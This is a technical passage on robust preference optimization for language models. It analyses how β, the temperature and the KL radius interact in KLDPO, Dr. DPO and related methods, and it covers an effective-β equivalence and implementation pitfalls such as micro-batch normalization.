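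Lowering τ to 0.1 raises each of these values to the tenth power. For β = 0.1 they become about 3.6, 22.9, 1,024 and 505,000, so the hardest pair gets 0.998 of the weight. For β = 0.01 they become 396, 629, 1,024 and 1,710, and the hardest pair gets 0.455. The next table adds the exact KL divergence from equal weights and the two approximations.

| β | τ | Share of the hardest pair | Exact implied radius (nats) | Var(ℓ)/(2τ²) | β²Var(h)/(8τ²) |
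|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.156 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 1.371 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.137 | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |

The first and third rows have the same ratio β/τ and almost the same weights, although their temperatures differ by a factor of ten. A developer who tuned τ = 0.1 at β = 0.01 and then raised β to 0.1 would go from moderately tilting the weights to training on one pair in four. Both approximations fail in the second row, where the ceiling is log 4 (1.386 nats).

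Dr. DPO is similarly sensitive to β, but it shifts weight away from hard pairs instead of toward them. At β′ = 1, it cuts the hardest pair's share from 0.25 to 0.11 when β = 0.1, but only to 0.23 when β = 0.01. A β′ that protects against flipped labels at one β may therefore do very little at a smaller β.

### Unfinished and converged training

The example holds h fixed while β changes. In real training, changing β also changes h, and the effect depends on how far the run has progressed.

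Early in training, the number of steps limits how far h can move. Xu and colleagues use Adam. With this optimizer, two runs of the same length but different β reach similar values of h, so the implied radius at a fixed τ grows roughly as β².

With plain gradient descent the dependence is stronger. In terms of the reward margin, the earlier equation for a single-label pair is

m + exp(m) − 1 = β²t.

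The reward margin depends on β and the training time t only through β²t. A run at β = 0.01 therefore needs 100 times as long as a run at β = 0.1 to reach the same reward margins and therefore the same weights. At a fixed early time, if the model learns some pairs faster than others, the spread of the losses is proportional to β² and the implied radius is proportional to β⁴. Reducing β tenfold then shrinks the implied radius by a factor of about 10,000.

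Once training converges to an optimum, β may no longer affect the tilt, provided that the labels disagree, which keeps the best margin finite, and the model is flexible enough to reach that margin. The KLDPO objective depends on the policy only through the reward margins m, so the same margins minimize it at every β. The losses, weights and implied radius at the optimum are then also the same at every β.

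For example, suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer one response, as in the earlier case, and τ = 1. KLDPO then minimizes the logarithm of

0.8·(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.2·(1 + exp(m)),

which is lowest at m = 0.69, half the plain DPO value of 1.39. At that point the loss is 0.41 for the majority's label and 1.10 for the minority's. The weights raise the minority's share of the comparisons from 20 to 33 percent, an implied radius of 0.049 nats. None of these figures depends on β. What changes is the departure from the reference model, since the policy needs h = 6.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 69 nats at β = 0.01. (The smaller margin also resembles plain DPO with a larger effective β, meaning the β at which plain DPO would reach the same optimum.)

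Preference datasets with one label per pair are likely to fall between these two cases. Developers can tell which case is closer by comparing reward margins from two runs with different β. If the margins at β = 0.01 are about a tenth of those at β = 0.1, the log-ratio margins are about the same in both runs, and the fixed temperature provides much less robustness at β = 0.01.

Some methods repeatedly return to the early phase. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt a model to unlabelled questions by treating its most common sampled answer as correct. Their variant of Dr. DPO lowers the temperature for a question when fewer of the 32 sampled answers agree, so that training on doubtful questions favors the pairs the model already ranks well. They derive this temperature from a KL radius for each question,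 but in practice they set it to a constant times the level of agreement, without using the spread of the losses.

The method also resets the reference model to the current model at every adaptation step. All log-ratio margins are therefore zero when a step begins, so every loss is log 2 and the first gradient is the same as with equal weights at any temperature. Wang and colleagues allow one or more gradient updates per step, and only updates after the first can weight examples unequally. In their ablation with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on a set of 83 competition problems was 45.8 percent with the varying temperature and 42.0 percent with a constant one. The temperature rule can explain this difference only through those later updates.

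### Solving for the temperature at a fixed radius

In the earlier two-pair example, shrinking both losses tenfold at a fixed radius left the weights unchanged. For mild tilts, the standard deviation of the weights is √(2ρ), which depends on neither β nor the losses.

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use this approach in a method called DRTO. It trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so its losses do not come from preference pairs. DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans, at points where the model gave the chosen token a probability below 0.05, and averages the PPO loss within each span. The KL version then finds the inverse temperature η that minimizes

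(1/η) log E[exp(ηL)] + ρ/η,

where L is the span loss and the average gives every response equal total weight. This is the KL dual from before with λ = 1/η. Jin and colleagues set ρ = 0.01 and solve for η once per training batch of 256 responses, using all the spans in the batch. They treat the resulting weights as constants when computing the gradient.

A DPO version of this procedure would remove most of the effect of β in the four-pair example. Suppose ρ is fixed at 0.112 nats, the radius implied by β = 0.1 and τ = 1. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers the matching temperature to about 0.11, and the hardest pair's share falls from 0.45 to 0.43, whereas it would fall to 0.27 if τ stayed at 1. The share still falls slightly because β changes the shape of the loss distribution as well as its scale. At the radius of 0.01 used in DRTO, which is a mild setting, the shares are 0.31 and 0.30.

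Searching for the temperature adds little training time. On the mathematics task, the KL version of DRTO took 11 hours and 41 minutes to train. A chi-squared version, which needs no search because its loss is the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation, took 11 hours and 36 minutes. Jin and colleagues don't test how much the search improves results. Their ablations remove the token-level reward and the division into spans, but none replaces the solved temperature with a fixed one.

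Their results also show why a radius can be interpreted only together with its divergence. The chi-squared version uses ρ = 0.1, which adds 0.32 standard deviations to the mean loss, while the KL version uses ρ = 0.01, which adds about 0.14. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chi-squared version scored 22.4 percent and the KL version 18.8 percent. The divergence or the strength of the tilt could explain this gap, but so could chance, because each result comes from one training run.

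A fixed radius has the drawback of reweighting examples just as strongly when their losses are nearly equal. Suppose that after a few updates at β = 0.1 the log-ratio margins have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The losses then have a standard deviation of 0.0005, and a radius of 0.01 requires a temperature of about 0.0035. The weights have a standard deviation of 14 percent of their mean, as they would later in training, although the differences between losses may be mostly noise. A fixed temperature of τ = 1 would leave the weights almost equal.

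The radius also has to suit the batch size. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) describes an earlier method that solves for the temperature from a KL radius, using minibatch averages because a pass over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation. The paper tests radii of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. In a batch of n equally weighted examples, reweighting can produce a KL divergence of at most log n. A radius of 10 nats exceeds that limit in any batch of fewer than about 22,000 examples, so all the weight goes to the example with the highest loss.

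A different ambiguity set can make the worst-case distribution independent of β. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer one response to the other. The adversary may replace q with any p for which (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ, and it shifts probability towards the label that contradicts the model's ranking. The largest shift is √(ρq(1 − q)), or 0.04 for q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.01. β does not alter this shift because it does not change which response the model ranks higher. It still affects the resulting increase in expected loss, which is 0.04 times the size of m in this example.

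### The gradient penalty in WDPO

The strength of WDPO's gradient penalty depends on β as well. The penalty needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input z, but tokens are integers and have no gradient, so Xu and colleagues use the output of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. By the chain rule,

∇_z ℓ = −βσ(−m)·∇_z h.

The algorithm as published adds ρ₀ times the root mean square of this gradient. The implemented version drops the square root, which gives each pair the penalty

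ρ₀‖∇_z ℓ‖² = ρ₀β²σ(−m)²‖∇_z h‖².

At h = 0, the coefficient of ‖∇_z h‖² is 0.0025ρ₀ for β = 0.1 and 0.000025ρ₀ for β = 0.01, so it is 100 times larger at the higher β. For the other pairs in the example, the factor σ(−m)² changes this ratio to 7 at h = 20, 32 at h = 10 and 194 at h = −10. A smaller β therefore weakens the penalty most on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The ordinary DPO gradient is proportional to β near h = 0, so a tenfold change in β shifts the balance between loss and penalty by a factor of 10, not 100. This ratio matters most under Adam, which rescales the loss and penalty gradients together. The original penalty, with the square root, is also proportional to β and would have kept the balance roughly constant. With the squared penalty, the same ρ₀ is relatively weaker at β = 0.01, which Xu and colleagues used in their LLaMA experiments, than at β = 0.1, which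 they used in their emotion experiments.

Xu and colleagues drop the square root because averages over small batches made the penalty noisy. They justify this with the inequality √x < x, where x is the mean squared gradient of the loss, and present the squared form as an upper bound on the original. The inequality holds only for x > 1, and x contains a factor of β². If all pairs are at h = 0, x exceeds 1 only when the root mean square of ‖∇_z h‖ is above 2/β, which is 20 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.01. Below that level, the squared penalty is smaller than the original, so it is not an upper bound.

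The penalty's dependence on β can disappear at convergence, as with KLDPO. If the policy reaches the same reward margin m for every input at both values of β, then h = m/β and ∇_z h = ∇_z m/β. The penalty becomes ρ₀σ(−m)²‖∇_z m‖², which does not depend on β.

*TPO* (2026) also uses a Wasserstein distance, but it keeps the two responses fixed when the label shifts. This gives a one-sided penalty on the DPO margin m, scaled by the radius. Reversing a label raises the loss by m, since log(1 + exp(m)) − log(1 + exp(−m)) = m, so moving a probability of ρ to the reversed label adds ρm = ρβh when m is positive. At a given h, the penalty is linear in β. Near h = 0 the DPO loss also changes in proportion to β, so changing β does not alter the relative strength of the two. The penalty also makes the optimal margin finite for pairs with a single label. With ρ = 0.1, that optimum is m = log 9, or about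 2.2, at any β, which corresponds to h = 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01.

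## When do the two settings do the same thing?

In the earlier example with 80 percent agreement and τ = 1, KLDPO halved the optimal reward margin. Plain DPO with twice the β would produce the same policy. More generally, under idealized conditions, KLDPO at temperature τ has the same optimum as plain DPO with an effective β of

β(1 + 1/τ).

The proof below is a new derivation from the published objectives. A literature search found no earlier version for DPO, although the corresponding results for classification and data compression are known.

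### The effective β of KLDPO

The result needs three assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators prefer one response to another with probability p, then logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) equals the difference between the two rewards.
- The training distribution is the whole population, so each pair of responses occurs with both labels, in the proportions p and 1 − p.
- The policy class contains the plain DPO optimum and every policy that multiplies all of its margins by a common factor.

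Xu and colleagues define the KL ambiguity set over complete records, so the adversary can change the labels as well as the mix of pairs.

Take one pair of responses, and let m be the reward margin of the first over the second. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) when the annotator preferred the first response and log(1 + exp(m)) otherwise. Minimizing τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)] is the same as minimizing E[exp(ℓ/τ)], because the logarithm is an increasing function. This average is a weighted sum over pairs, and each pair contributes

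p(1 + exp(−m))^(1/τ) + (1 − p)(1 + exp(m))^(1/τ).

Since 1 + exp(−m) = exp(−m)(1 + exp(m)), the derivative with respect to m is

(1/τ)(1 + exp(m))^(1/τ − 1) · [(1 − p)exp(m) − p·exp(−m/τ)].

The bracket rises with m and crosses zero once, where exp(m(1 + 1/τ)) = p/(1 − p). The minimum is therefore at

m = logit(p)/(1 + 1/τ).

A single policy must reach this minimum for all pairs. Its margins are differences between implicit rewards, so the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the values of logit(p) add up in the same way, and they still do after each is divided by 1 + 1/τ. The third assumption then guarantees that such a policy exists. Dividing m by β gives h = logit(p)/(β(1 + 1/τ)), which is the plain DPO optimum at the effective β.

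For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Objective | Effective β | Reward margin m | Log-ratio margin h (nats) | Factor applied to the reference model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.1 | 1.39 | 13.9 | about 1,000,000 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 6.9 | about 1,000 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

At the optimum, the adversary's label probability equals σ(m), the model's own predicted preference. In the example with τ = 1, both are 67 percent. The KLDPO model is therefore calibrated for the worst case instead of the training population. Plain DPO at the effective β yields the same policy, so it has the same worst-case loss if the loss is computed with the original β.

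The margin has the same sign as logit(p) at every temperature, which limits how much KLDPO can help a minority. If 20 percent of users prefer the second response and nothing in the prompt identifies them, KLDPO moves the model closer to indifference but never makes it favor their answer. If the prompt does identify them, for instance by naming a country, plain DPO already learns both groups' preferences, and KLDPO shrinks both groups' margins by the same factor.

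The result applies to Xu and colleagues' theoretical setting if the true reward and the reference model both belong to their log-linear class, where a policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters up to normalization. The KLDPO optimum then lies on the straight line between the reference parameters and the plain DPO optimum. Plain DPO at the effective β has the same target, and its error bound shrinks faster with the number of records. The KLDPO bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially as the temperature falls. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that KLDPO needs more data, but they give no statistical reason to prefer KLDPO here.

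### A fixed radius

With a fixed radius ρ, training minimizes the KL dual jointly over the policy and the temperature λ. The calculation above holds for every positive λ, including the optimal value λ*. All margins therefore shrink by a factor of 1 + 1/λ*, and the effective β is β(1 + 1/λ*).

This factor doesn't depend on β, but it does depend on how much annotators agree. Suppose ρ = 0.01. If p = 0.8 for every pair, λ* is about 3.2 and the effective β is 1.3β. If p = 0.6 for every pair, λ* is 0.42 and the effective β is 3.4β. A fixed τ would give the same effective β in both datasets. When the radius is large enough for the adversary to make both responses in every pair equally likely to be preferred, λ* and all margins are zero, and no finite β gives the same result. This happens at a radius of about 0.02 nats for p = 0.6 and about 0.22 nats for p = 0.8.

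### Dr. DPO lowers the effective β

Dr. DPO gives low-loss records more weight, so 1/τ becomes −1/β′ in the derivation. For β′ > 1, the optimum is

m = logit(p)/(1 − 1/β′),

and the effective β is β(1 − 1/β′). A temperature of β′ = 2, which Wu and colleagues describe as risk-tolerant, halves the effective β. In the example above, h rises from 13.9 to 27.7 nats.

At the default of β′ = 1, the loss becomes −log E[σ(m)]. It keeps falling as the margin m grows in favour of the majority's answer, so there is no finite optimum and the effective β is zero. When β′ is below 1, the loss can also fall in the other direction. At β′ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, training pushes a margin that starts below −1.39 towards minus infinity, so the model keeps the minority's ranking.

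Larger margins can partly undo label noise. If 40 percent of labels are flipped at random, a preference probability of 0.8 appears in the data as 0.56, and its logit falls from 1.39 to 0.24. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1.21 would restore the original margin, but so would plain DPO with β divided by 5.7. Neither change restores the margin for every pair, since a pair with a preference probability of 0.95 would need a factor of 8.1 rather than 5.7.

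The variant by Wang and colleagues lowers the temperature on doubtful questions as a precaution. But the formula implies that a lower temperature would produce a larger margin, or no finite margin at all, if training on mixed labels ran to its optimum. The precaution therefore depends on stopping training well before that point.

### Known forms of the result

Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, study a family of losses called α-loss. For two classes it is

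(α/(α − 1))·(1 − (1 + exp(−m))^(1/α − 1)).

Setting α = τ/(1 + τ) turns this into τ(exp(ℓ/τ) − 1), whose average has the same minimizer as the KLDPO objective. Sypherd and colleagues, extending a result by Liao and colleagues, prove that the optimal classifier raises the true label probabilities to the power α and renormalizes them. For two labels, this gives the formula above, m = α·logit(p). Dr. DPO with β′ > 1 corresponds to α = β′/(β′ − 1), and β′ = 1 corresponds to α = ∞, where the optimal classifier puts all its probability on the most likely label. KLDPO at τ = 1 corresponds to α = 1/2, the exponential loss used in AdaBoost.

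They add label flips and class imbalance to three image datasets (MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10) and conclude that the best α usually lies between 0.8 and 8, which would mean an effective β between 1.25β and 0.125β. The temperatures of 0.005 to 0.1 in the leaderboard experiments of Xu and colleagues would give 201β to 11β. Image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models, but if the equivalence applied, those temperatures would have a much stronger effect than the best α values for images.

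The same minimization occurs in data compression, where −log σ(m) is the ideal code length for a label that the model predicts with probability σ(m). *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) describes Campbell's coding problem, which minimizes the logarithm of an average exponential of code length instead of the average length. With lengths multiplied by 1/τ in the exponential, the ideal code is again based on probabilities raised to the power τ/(1 + τ). *Source coding with escort distributions and Renyi entropy bounds* (2011) notes that such a code penalizes long codewords and may give improbable symbols shorter codewords than the standard code does. Likewise, the minority label in the KLDPO example has a loss of 1.10 instead of 1.61 at τ = 1.

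A different kind of robustness leads to the same rescaling. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) describes a method by Hong and colleagues that assumes a perturbed annotator prefers a response with probability σ(Δr/τ), where Δr is the reward difference. Plain DPO on such labels learns the reward differences divided by τ, which has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by τ.

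### Reweighting only the prompts

KLDPO shrinks the margins only because its adversary can change the labels. Suppose the adversary can change how often each prompt occurs but must leave the choice of responses and the label probabilities alone. Let c(x) be the average loss on prompt x over its response pairs and both labels. The penalized robust objective is then

τ log E_x[exp(c(x)/τ)].

This expression increases with every c(x). For each pair, the average loss over the two labels is smallest at m = logit(p), so the plain DPO optimum minimizes every c(x) at once. The optimum is therefore the same as for plain DPO at any τ. The same holds for a fixed radius and for other divergences that only reweight the existing prompts, because no reweighting can make another policy better.

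The worst-case loss does rise, because the adversary puts more weight on prompts where annotators disagree. That extra loss comes from the disagreement, so no policy can remove it.

Mandal and colleagues aim to maintain a model's performance when the prompts change. They present a robust DPO and a robust version of the older two-stage procedure. The adversary in their reward-learning stage can change the labels because it works on complete preference triples, within a total variation distance (the share of probability that has to move). Unlike the KL adversary, it moves probability from the records with the lowest loss to those with the highest. This reduces the largest margins and can leave smaller ones unchanged, so no single effective β describes it.

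The policy-optimization stage reweights only the prompts. For a given reward model, the usual KL-penalized solution is optimal on every prompt, so if the policy class contains that solution, it is also optimal for the robust objective. At that optimum, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals β log Z(x) for every response, so the weights would depend only on the prompt, even though the algorithm computes them from one sampled response.

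*TPO* has separate radii for group shares, prompts and labels. Under the same assumptions, the prompt radius does not change the optimum of *TPO*'s theoretical objective. It can have an effect in the practical version, which perturbs prompt embeddings while keeping the recorded responses. The group radius matters when groups disagree about the same pair and the prompt does not identify the group.

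Suppose group A supplies 90 percent of the records and group B the rest, and both groups compare two kinds of pairs equally often. On one kind, both groups prefer the first response with probability 0.8. On the other, group A prefers it with probability 0.9 and group B with probability 0.1. Plain DPO gives the two kinds margins of 1.39 and 1.52. If the adversary may move 40 percent of the total weight between groups, it gives the groups equal weight. The margins become 1.39 and 0, which no change in β can produce. This method requires a group label for each record.

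### Uncertainty about the labels alone

DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps the prompts and responses fixed and protects each pair separately against errors in the label probability. The estimate q of that probability can come from averaging several votes, repeatedly querying a language-model judge, or using a reward model's scores.

The adversary works within a chi-squared ball and, as described earlier, can shift q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)) against the model's ranking. This raises the expected loss by the shift times the size of m. Apart from clipping at 0 and 1, the robust loss is therefore the soft-label DPO loss, which averages the losses for both labels with weights q and 1 − q, plus

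√(ρq(1 − q))·|m|.

At a radius of 0.1, the largest the paper tests, clipping affects only pairs on which the model contradicts more than 90 percent of the annotators, and it does not change the optimum.

For q > 1/2, setting the derivative to zero gives σ(m) = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), as long as the right-hand side exceeds 1/2. If it does not, the interval around q contains one half, and the optimal margin is exactly zero. This happens when

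|q − 1/2| ≤ ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)).

At ρ = 0.1, every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65 has an optimal margin of zero. At ρ = 0.008, the range narrows to about 0.46 to 0.54.

Label smoothing also replaces the recorded labels with less certain ones. It treats each label as wrong with probability ε, which changes p to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Conservative DPO, one of Wu and colleagues' baselines, does this. The next table gives the optimal margin for a single pair under each objective.

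| Preference probability | Plain DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| 1 | no finite optimum | no finite optimum | no finite optimum | 2.20 |

KLDPO halves every finite margin. DPO-PRO removes weak preferences and retains most of a strong one, while label smoothing reduces strong preferences the most. A single change in β can therefore reproduce only the KLDPO column. The DPO-PRO margins may not all be attainable together. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C with probability 0.94. DPO-PRO would assign margins of 0.72 to each of the first two comparisons and 1.87 to the third, but a policy's margin for A over C must equal the sum of the other two, which here is 1.44, so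 the trained margins have to be a compromise.

An appendix to the DPO-PRO paper mentions that a KL ball around q would also work. Each pair would then have its own effective β. At a radius of 0.01, the effective β would be 1.3β for a pair with q = 0.8 and 3.4β for a pair with q = 0.6, the same values calculated above for two whole datasets. KLDPO has a single radius for the dataset, so one multiplier applies to every pair.

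The DPO-PRO paper calls balls over complete records overly conservative because the adversary can give weight to very unlikely prompts or responses. Under the three assumptions, this is harmless because reweighting pairs doesn't change the optimum. The objection applies when the model can't fit all pairs at once.

The paper's main experiment trains a Phi-3-mini model on UltraFeedback, a set of preference comparisons, with β = 0.25 throughout. A reward model supplies the preference probabilities, and noise then mixes each one with its opposite. At the high noise level of 0.6, every training probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and favors the response the reward model considers worse. With ρ = 0.1, the optimal margin is zero for every such pair, so the best policy is the reference model. DPO-PRO had a win rate of 24.1 percent here, compared with 21.8 percent for plain DPO. Learning less from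 the reversed preferences could explain the advantage, but a very large β would also have limited what the model learned. The paper doesn't report the supervised model's win rate or vary β, so its results can't show whether the advantage is specific to DPO-PRO or would also come from a larger β.

Its comparison with Dr. DPO is also hard to interpret. The appendix gives the Dr. DPO loss as β′ log E[exp(ℓ/β′)], which is the KLDPO objective. If the code follows this formula, the baseline raises the effective β instead of lowering it.

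When q is 0 or 1, the interval contains only q, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. The paper suggests smoothing such labels first for more robustness. An estimated q can be 0 or 1 even when the true probability is not. For a public-health task, the researchers asked a language-model judge about each pair ten times. If the judge's true probability of choosing the first response were 0.8 and its answers were independent, all ten would favor that response in about 11 percent of cases, and DPO-PRO would then apply no penalty.

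### Where the equivalence fails

For a KL ball over complete records, changing β can do anything robustness can, unless one of the three assumptions fails or training stops before the optimum. Several of these exceptions usually apply in real preference training.

When pairs share parameters, a model may be unable to fit them all and has to trade some off against others. KLDPO changes how it makes that trade-off. Suppose a reward model has one parameter for detail and one for humor, and adds them when one response has more of both. In 60 percent of comparisons, the responses differ only in detail, and 99 percent of annotators prefer the more detailed one. In 35 percent, they differ only in humor, and 67 percent prefer the funnier one. In the remaining 5 percent, one response has more of both, and 90 percent prefer the other. No values of the two parameters can fit all three preferences.

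Plain DPO gives detail a margin of 2.45 and humor a margin of 0.20. KLDPO at τ = 1 gives 1.27 and −0.08, which reverses the ranking on humor. This reduces the loss on the rare combined pairs but makes the model wrong about the majority's preference in 35 percent of comparisons. Changing β in plain DPO only rescales the two parameters, so it cannot reverse either ranking.

The average loss on the combined pairs falls from 2.46 to 1.34. Most of this improvement does not require a robust method, because plain DPO with twice the β would halve both margins and reduce the loss on these pairs to 1.43, measured with the original β. The example needs at least two parameters because, if a single parameter scaled all the margins, KLDPO and plain DPO would move it in the same direction from the reference model, and some effective β would reproduce the KLDPO result.

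The equivalence can hold even with few records. If several annotators labelled each pair and the model could match every observed frequency, the proof would hold with those frequencies in place of p. But sampling error means that observed log-odds rarely add up as Bradley–Terry requires. The model then cannot match every frequency, even if the population satisfies the assumption, and KLDPO and plain DPO may fit the data differently.

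**Deterministic labels.** With one label per pair, a model flexible enough to fit each pair has no finite optimal margin under plain DPO, as explained earlier. Dividing an infinite logit by 1 + 1/τ leaves it infinite, so neither objective has a finite optimal margin to compare. In the leaderboard experiments, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, which also fixes the label. The formula would turn the β = 0.01 used in those runs into an effective β between 0.11 and 2.01, but it can't predict what the models learned.

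**Early stopping.** Before training reaches the optimum, the order in which a model learns its pairs also matters. If a model trained with plain gradient descent learns one of two pairs ten times as fast as the other, and each pair has one label, the faster pair reaches a margin of 1 when the slower one is at 0.13. KLDPO at τ = 0.1 would then raise the slower pair's gradient coefficient from 0.47β to 0.90β and cut the faster pair's from 0.27β to 0.02β. Changing β would multiply both coefficients by the same number at those margins. Xu and colleagues trained their KLDPO models for two epochs, when plain DPO did best, so the order of learning could have affected their results.

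Preference accuracy is a simple check on whether the equivalence holds in a given experiment. It is the fraction of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, so it depends only on the sign of the margin. If the equivalence held, changing β or τ would not change the accuracy. Neither would using Dr. DPO, even at β′ = 1, where the margins grow without limit but keep their signs.

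On Anthropic HH with 40 percent of labels flipped, Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.8 percent for Dr. DPO and 55.2 percent for plain DPO. If this gap is larger than the variation between training runs, Dr. DPO did more than rescale the margins. At the same β of 0.1, the KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for plain DPO, although Dr. DPO should move further at the optimum. Conservative DPO had an accuracy of 55.3 percent, almost the same as plain DPO, as one would expect from a method that mainly shrinks margins.

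## When does robust training become plain DPO?

Robust training can reduce to plain DPO at the same β, and then the robustness setting has no effect. For KLDPO and Dr. DPO, this happens whenever the pairs that share a normalizing sum have equal weights. A normal-looking loss curve does not rule it out, because several of the causes leave the average loss close to plain DPO's.

### Equal losses at the start

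When training starts from the reference model, every pair initially has a loss of log 2, so the KL weights are equal at any temperature. Plain DPO, KLDPO and Dr. DPO therefore make the same first update, with a coefficient of β/2 for each pair. At this step, the logged losses have a mean of 0.693 and a standard deviation of zero.

The weights vary more when the losses vary more. Near h = 0, the weights' standard deviation divided by their mean is about β/(2τ) times the standard deviation of the log-ratio margin h. At β = 0.1 and τ = 1, this ratio reaches 10 percent when the standard deviation of h is about 2 nats. At β = 0.01 and the same τ, that takes about 20 nats. At β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, the lowest temperature that Xu and colleagues report, 0.1 nats is enough.

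Learning-rate warm-up prolongs the early phase. Xu and colleagues report training their LLaMA models for eight epochs, with the learning rate rising over the first 10 percent, or 0.8 epochs. If the two-epoch KLDPO results come from those runs, the learning rate was rising for the first 40 percent of the training that produced them.

If a developer continues training a model against an older reference, the losses are unequal at the start, so the example weights matter from the first step. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can also make the initial losses differ slightly if it is active in only one of the two models.

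WDPO doesn't reweight examples, but its theoretical penalty also vanishes at the start of training. The trained and reference models then agree on every input, so h is zero everywhere and ∇_z h = 0. Code that differentiates only the trained model's log-probabilities would compute a nonzero penalty. Xu and colleagues don't specify which version they use.

### A temperature far above the loss spread

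Later in training, the weights can stay nearly equal because τ is large compared with the standard deviation of the losses. The ratio of that standard deviation to τ is the quantity to monitor. When it is below about 0.1, most weights are within 10 percent of their average. Raising τ lowers the ratio, but so does a smaller β, a shorter run or a batch of equally difficult pairs.

In Dr. DPO, a large β′ has the same effect as a large τ. At the default of β′ = 1, the weight of a pair is proportional to σ(m), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the effective sample size is 95 percent of the batch size. It falls to 82 percent if they are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The default therefore reweights pairs only mildly until the model has learned strong preferences.

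### Small micro-batches

Software for training large models usually divides each batch among several devices, and each device may process its share in smaller pieces called micro-batches. If the code normalizes the weights within a micro-batch, each pair is weighted relative only to the other pairs in that micro-batch.

*Dr. DPO*, the code repository for the method, passes a list of losses to the formula −β′ log(mean of exp(−ℓ/β′)). If the list contains a single loss, this becomes

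−β′ log exp(−ℓ/β′) = ℓ,

which is the plain DPO loss at any β′. The repository's example command uses a batch of 64, two accumulation steps and four GPUs. If the trainer divides the batch both ways, each calculation covers eight pairs.

When tilts are mild and pairs are assigned to batches at random, normalizing over b pairs shrinks the average shift in a pair's weight to 1 − 1/b of its value in a very large batch. This factor is zero for one pair, 1/2 for two and 7/8 for eight, so with eight pairs the reweighting is only slightly weaker on average.

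The weights also become noisier, because they depend on which pairs are processed together. The four pairs in the earlier example have log-ratio margins of 20, 10, 0 and −10 nats. At β = 0.1 and τ = 1, KLDPO gives the hardest pair 45 percent of the weight when it normalizes over all four. If two devices each normalize over two pairs, its share of the total weight is 33, 37 or 38 percent, depending on the other pair on the same device.

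At τ = 0.1, normalizing over all four pairs would give the hardest pair 99.8 percent of the weight, but the two-device arrangement limits it to 50 percent. The other half goes to the other device. If that device holds the pairs with margins of 20 and 10, the pair with a margin of 10 receives 43 percent of the total. Normalizing over all four pairs would give it about 0.005 percent, because the model already ranks it correctly.

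Xu and colleagues encountered this noise in KLDPO. They added an all-gather step, which collects the losses from all devices, so that the mean loss in their weight formula covers the full batch. But the mean cancels when the weights are normalized, so gathering helps only if the normalizing sum also covers all the collected losses, or if the code omits normalization. They mention only the mean when describing this step.

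Gradient accumulation alone does not solve the problem. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation* describes the method as processing several mini-batches in turn, adding their gradients and then updating the model once. Eight pairs per device and four accumulation steps give an effective batch size of 32. But the program normally computes each mini-batch's gradient before the losses of later mini-batches are available, so the robust loss weights each pair only against others in the same mini-batch. Accumulating 64 single-pair gradients under Dr. DPO gives exactly the gradient of plain DPO with a batch of 64.

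In their emotion experiments, Xu and colleagues used an effective batch of 64 on one GPU with two accumulation steps, so each accumulation step probably covered 32 pairs. Gathering across devices would not combine the two halves, but with 32 pairs in each calculation, the split should matter little for mild tilts.

One pass through the data is enough to compute the exact full-batch gradient. The model's parameters stay fixed during accumulation, so the program can keep separate totals of exp(ℓ/τ)∇ℓ and exp(ℓ/τ) over all pairs. Dividing the first total by the second before the update gives the normalized KLDPO gradient. The same method works across devices, and for Dr. DPO with exp(−ℓ/β′) in place of exp(ℓ/τ).

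Small temperatures can make these sums too large for 32-bit arithmetic. At τ = 0.005, exp(ℓ/τ) overflows for any loss above 0.44, which includes the starting loss of 0.693. Subtracting log 2 from every loss leaves the weights unchanged and raises the limit to 1.14.

One can detect micro-batch normalization by changing τ by a factor of 100 on a saved batch after the losses have separated. If the gradient stays the same, the weights have no effect.

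### Pairs that the model has already fitted

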